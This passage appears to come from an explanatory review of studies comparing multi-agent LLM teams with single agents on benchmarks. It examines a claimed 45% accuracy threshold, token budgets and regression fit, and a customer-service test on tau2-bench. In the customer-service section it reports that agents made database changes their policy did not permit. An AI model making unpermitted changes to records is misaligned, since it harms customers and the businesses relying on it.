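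This explanation is plausible, but division of labour can't account for the whole gain on financial analysis. The independent team, with no orchestrator and no communication, improved by 57%, about 70% of the centralised team's gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching more widely and keeping everything found. Joining three outputs without comparing them also suits a research report much better than a sequence of moves, which may be one reason the same architecture did so badly in PlanCraft.

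The teams may also have had more computation. Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, while centralised teams took 27.7. The limits they describe allow a single agent ten steps, while three agents with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. The centralised teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Testing a single agent with a limit of 45 steps would show how much of the finance gain requires a team. The losses in PlanCraft are more convincing, since extra steps should not have made the teams worse.

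The study also tested whether the stronger of two models should be the orchestrator or the workers. On web research, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than the reverse, with models from each of the three developers. For example, a GPT-5 nano orchestrator with GPT-5 workers scored 21%, while a GPT-5 orchestrator with GPT-5 nano workers scored 19%. The differences were only two to five points on 100 tasks, and teams made up entirely of strong models scored higher than either arrangement.

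### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that teams stop paying once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from a regression that predicts success from model capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and other measures. Two of its terms determine whether adding agents helps:

effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent accuracy.

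Accuracy here is measured in standard deviations from its mean. The effect is zero at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the mean, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The equation predicts a gain below that point and a loss above it. The reasoning is that a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, while the team still has to spend effort coordinating.

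The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The declining benefit is also uncertain. Its coefficient of −0.236 has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent, but configurations on the same benchmark have much in common, and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105. They still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, citing the coefficient for single-agent accuracy by itself, which remained significant. That coefficient is positive and shows only that success is higher where single agents also do well, not that the benefit of adding agents declines.

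Kim and colleagues also checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. Choosing the best team after seeing the scores favours the teams, especially with only 20 tasks per combination. In the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, the best team always won, but by the paper's scores the average of the four teams beat the single agent in only six and lost in three. A low single-agent score therefore suggests that some team might help, but a designer still has to find out which one.

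The losses above the threshold are stronger evidence, since even the best of four teams lost to the single agent in six of seven cases. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where one team scored 70% and the single agent 65%, a difference of one task.

Chance can also create the appearance of a threshold, as Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, explain. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent has an unlucky run, its measured accuracy is too low and the team's gain is too high, and a lucky run does the opposite. Plotting gains against single-agent scores therefore produces a downward slope even if capability makes no difference. If β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences, the measured slope tends towards

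λβ − (1 − λ).

If β is zero and a fifth of the variation is noise, the measured slope is −0.2. With 20 tasks per combination, the noise is large enough that the 95% interval around a typical score extends about 20 points either way.

Results with three newer models on web research are nevertheless consistent with the idea. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The two Gemini models scored lower alone and gained more, although these comparisons also use the best of four teams.

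### Error amplification and predictive fit

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, and not ratios of failure rates. The average success rates in the same table are 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centralised teams. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% against 53.4%), and centralised teams failed about equally often (53.7%).

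The larger figures are hard to interpret. Independent agents never communicate, and the study records no coordination failures for them, yet their amplification factor is the highest. The factor by itself did not significantly predict success in the regression (p = 0.658), although its interaction with single-agent accuracy did. A count of specific errors gives more direct evidence that an orchestrator's checks can help. Agents in independent teams left out facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams.

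The full regression explains about 37% of the variance in success rates among configurations held out of the fit (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A regression using only model capability, number of tools and number of agents gives an R² of 0.360. Adding the single-agent baseline, the measures of overhead, messages, redundancy and error amplification, and the interaction terms increases the number of parameters from 4 to 20 but raises R² by only 0.013. The measures of how agents coordinate therefore explain very little beyond what the first three variables explain.

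Choosing the best architecture may be easier than predicting its exact score. Kim and colleagues report that the regression identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but it was wrong for all three newer models, predicting that the hybrid team would be best when a centralised or decentralised team was better.

The regression also suggests that inefficient teams do worse on tasks with many tools, but this result too loses significance once the analysis allows for similarities within benchmarks (the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205). WorkBench has the most tools, 16, and is one of the three benchmarks where the decentralised team improved on the single agent.

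### Agent teams that serve customers

Yang and Shi cite two 2025 comparisons by companies that build agent systems. They give Anthropic's engineering report as an example of large gains from coordinating several agents, though with many times the tokens of a single agent. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared a single agent with two kinds of team but did not give them equal computation. A 2026 study by Tran and Kiela did fix the number of thinking tokens, and the single agent did best or tied at every budget except the smallest.

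Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, which none of Kim and colleagues' six benchmarks covers. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent follows a company's written policy while helping a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom provider. Another model played the customer. The team of agents had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an advisor on company policy. The single agent did all three jobs. Each comparison used the same model for both, and the study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations.

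The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation (its 75th percentile). Even so, the team scored significantly lower in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the study's basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 points lower (95% interval 12 to 44). The largest drop was for Gemini 3 Flash on telecom, where success fell from 91.3% with the single agent to 10.7% with the team.

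In two of the 13 combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the threshold under which the rule predicts that a team will help. The team instead lost by 13 points in one and 22 in the other. Results varied too much between domains to show whether the team's losses grow as the single agent gets stronger. In the tied combination, where the single agent scored 42.7%, the team led by ten points after Yang and Shi switched the customer to the benchmark's default model.

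About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. With the limit removed on three combinations, the team matched the single agent on two of them, at 2.7 and 5.5 times the tokens, and remained ten points behind on the third. Dividing the jobs also did not clearly reduce the errors it was meant to catch. The single agent made database changes it should not have made in 55 of its 1,950 conversations, and the team did so in 43 of its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

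The team's orchestrator was not given the definitions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that did not exist or specified the wrong inputs. The database agent carried out only about 25% of the orders for changes exactly as written, well below the 90% that Yang and Shi had required in advance. Giving the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix. Because of this serious design flaw, the results are stronger evidence against this team than against dividing the work in general.

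An additional control addresses the question the diagnostic panel left open. In it, one agent planned each action, checked it against the policy and then reviewed its own draft, in a single context and with the same token limit as the team.

| Domain and model | Single agent | One agent that plans and reviews | Team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
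| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The extra planning and checking made no detectable difference to a single agent, although it used about five times as many tokens. Dividing the same work among three agents lowered success on both telecom combinations, by 24 and 8 points. Some of that loss may come from missing tool definitions rather than the division of work, because the planning agent could see the definitions and the team's orchestrator could not.
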